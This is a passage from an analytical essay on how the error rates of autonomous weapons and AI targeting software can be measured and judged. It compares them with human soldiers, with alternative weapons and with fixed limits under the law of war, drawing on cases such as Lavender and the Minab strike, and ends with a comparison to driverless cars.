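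Ramos argues persuasively that such scenes are hard to read. But he gives no evidence of how often soldiers read them correctly, and in his own case trained people with every advantage misread the scene. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because machines lack human understanding and compassion.

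Arkin's argument also faces a technical objection, because attempts to turn the laws of war and rules of engagement into software had mostly failed, according to a review of 45 articles (Cools and Maathuis, 2024). *Trust or Bust*, as the review is titled, found no practical way for software to reproduce the judgement of whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm. The articles date from 2013 to 2023, so they can't show what newer models can do. But Arkin's claim was about what machines might become able to do, so anyone relying on it now has to show that a particular weapon can make these judgements.

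The comparison between humans and autonomous weapons may be badly framed. Bo (2025) rejects both treating them as rivals and comparing their errors. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones, since people choose where to send either kind. This seems right, because a drone with excellent software could still do worse than a rifle platoon if its commander sent it into a crowded market.

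Some critics would not accept any error rate, however low. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than other critics admit, but argues that such targeting would still be wrong.

### How often soldiers get it wrong

Arkin's standard requires a human error rate, and nobody seems to have published a usable one. Lewis (2018) comes closest, using CNA's analyses of real operations. He reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces were responsible for in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch. Lewis also reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003.

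These figures show that human error is common enough to matter, but they are shares of casualties rather than failure rates. If the Iraqi army had inflicted ten times as many casualties and American soldiers had made the same mistakes, friendly fire would have caused about 2% of casualties instead of 17%.

To calculate a human error rate, researchers would need to know how many people soldiers looked at and correctly left alone. A hundred wrong identifications would be an error rate of 1% in 10,000 decisions, but 0.01% in a million. Armies record shootings much more often than decisions not to shoot. They also miss some casualties, especially after air strikes in places their investigators can't reach.

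The human failure rate isn't fixed either. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan changed how it planned operations, for example by first observing normal civilian life in an area. Lewis says the available data suggest that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. A machine that did better than the soldiers of 2008 might therefore do worse than those of 2012. The fair comparison is with well-trained people who follow the best procedures available and who may use software to check what they see.

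### Existing weapons and fixed limits

A second standard is whatever weapon the army would otherwise use. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that testers should compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives instead of judging it alone.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre and might damage the offices. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it would mistake some brooms for rifles and some telephones for pistols, and would shoot three to five of the civilians.

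If there were 30 soldiers inside, 9–14% of the people the drone shot would be civilians. That would be a terrible result for recognition software, but the bomb's result would be worse, at 14–25%. The article concludes that bombing the building would be illegal if the attacker could send the drone.

This is a good argument when the bomb is a real option. But if the army would never have bombed the building, the civilians would live if it didn't send the drone. A weapon that does less harm per attack can do more harm in total if it makes commanders willing to attack more often, and testers can't detect that effect on a test range.

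The third yardstick is a fixed limit, such as one wrong engagement in 100. People could apply it without data on human error or on other weapons, but they would have to choose what to count. The software in the rare-target example meets a limit of 1% if they count the share of civilian objects it wrongly flags. If they count the share of its engagements that are wrong, it just about meets the limit in the open battle, but its error rate in the town is 50 times the limit. Any percentage limit also allows more harm as the army launches more weapons.

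A fixed limit can also rule out the less harmful choice, as a 1% limit would in the command centre example, or allow a poor weapon when a better one is available. It probably works best when it caps wrong engagements for one defined use and is applied alongside a comparison with the alternatives.

### What the law of war requires

Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also requires legal reviews of new weapons, contains the main rules on attacks. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* sets them out, there are four:

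- **Distinction.** Armed forces must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and may direct attacks only at the military ones. They also may not attack soldiers who are clearly surrendering or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.
- **No indiscriminate attacks.** An attack must be directed at a specific military objective, with a weapon that people can direct at one and whose effects they can limit.
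- **Proportionality.** Nobody may launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians.

The American strike on an Iranian girls' school in Minab on 28 February 2026, mentioned earlier, shows why the last rule matters. It killed at least 175 people, most of them children, and a US investigation preliminarily found that it resulted from a "targeting error", according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon's software for developing targets had reportedly warned that the intelligence needed rechecking. Sources told CNN that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*,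 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the sources are right, people again made a fatal error although the machine had given them the right information.

None of the four rules contains a failure rate. "Feasible" and "excessive" depend on the circumstances, and commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Measured failure rates therefore matter legally even without a fixed limit. A commander who has seen tests in which half of a drone's engagements in towns were wrong can't claim afterwards to have been surprised by similar errors.

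Scholars disagree about whether a weapon that is expected to select some civilians by mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Critics say it does, because the weapon aims at those civilians, whereas a bomb kills civilians incidentally. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that only people can carry out attacks, and that a person who sends a drone to destroy a command centre is attacking the command centre, even if the drone selects civilians by mistake. A bomb can't distinguish civilians from combatants at all, so a rule that forbade the drone would also forbid the bomb.

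That answer is fairly convincing for a drone confined to one military building. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a whole district for vehicles, because each vehicle is a separate target rather than part of a single military objective. The article itself accepts that autonomous weapons without limits on time and area could gravely endanger large areas.

They also disagree about whether the law needs numbers. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that it doesn't, because what matters is whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that using AI is turning the law's open-ended standards into more mechanical and objective ones. This shift is hard to avoid in software. Under the protocol, a person must be treated as a civilian "in case of doubt", and a soldier can apply that rule without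 saying how much doubt is too much. But a program needs a threshold, such as 90% or 99% certainty, and its developer will choose one if no law or policy does.

Armies that use AI to recommend targets already face this problem. An article in The Cove, a professional site for the Australian Army, describes a hypothetical officer who has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. If the score is accurate, about six in 100 targets with that score are wrong. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard the officer should apply.

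The best-known real figure is a disputed error rate of 10% for Lavender, software that helped Israel to list people as targets in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to journalists in 2024. The journalists also reported a list of 37,000 people and approvals that took about 20 seconds. If the error rate and the size of the list were right, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. The Israeli military called the figures "baseless in fact" and said that Lavender is a database that helps analysts and doesn't replace them.

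*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the case of Lavender to examine how precautions could reduce wrong identifications at each stage, from deciding who legally counts as a target to locating that person. This may be more useful than arguing about a single threshold because an army can check each stage separately, but someone still has to decide how much remaining error is acceptable.

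### Comparing war with roads

Driverless cars can be compared with human drivers, but autonomous weapons have no equivalent human benchmark. The people whom driverless cars put at risk also have some say in their use. Passengers can refuse to get in, and pedestrians can complain to a regulator that can take the cars off a freeway, as California did. Civilians in an enemy's town can't refuse a drone or vote out the government that sent it, and they get no benefit if it works.

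Failures are also judged differently on roads and in war. Waymo's comparison counts crashes whoever was at fault, while the test under the law of war is whether the commander acted reasonably. Lewis warned in 2018 that following the law wouldn't be enough to protect civilians. He cited a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary ones without ever being at fault. Waymo's record has made that figure out of date, but the warning still applies, because an army could act lawfully in every attack and still kill more civilians than it would have with better weapons or procedures.

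Armed forces can accept higher failure rates than civilians for some kinds of failure but not for others. People sometimes say that armed forces can accept higher rates in general, while The Diplomat's *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* sees "no reason why a higher failure rate would be more acceptable" to armed forces than to civilian regulators.

Armies accept lost drones and missed targets at rates that no city would accept for taxi breakdowns. Ukraine kept using small attack drones even though most of them failed to reach their targets, because each one was cheap and had nobody aboard.

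Militaries are much less tolerant of strikes on their own side. After just two mistaken shootdowns in 2003, commanders forbade Patriot crews to fire without permission. The people at risk were allied pilots, whose commanders could complain.

Civilians on the other side have no such commander. An army may well tolerate a higher rate of wrong strikes on them because others suffer the harm, but that doesn't make the rate acceptable. A better defence of a higher rate is that the alternative in war is often more harmful than a human driver. If an army would otherwise shell a village, a drone could do far more harm than any regulator would allow on a road and still save lives. As on the roads, the test is whether the machine does less harm than what it replaces. The army has to show that it would otherwise have shelled the village, and that it could lawfully have done so.

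An interceptor that defends its own side's towns is the closest military equivalent of a robotaxi, because the people under its flight path are both protected by it and at risk from its mistakes. In a democracy, they can judge whether the protection is worth the risk if the army tells them how often the interceptor fails.
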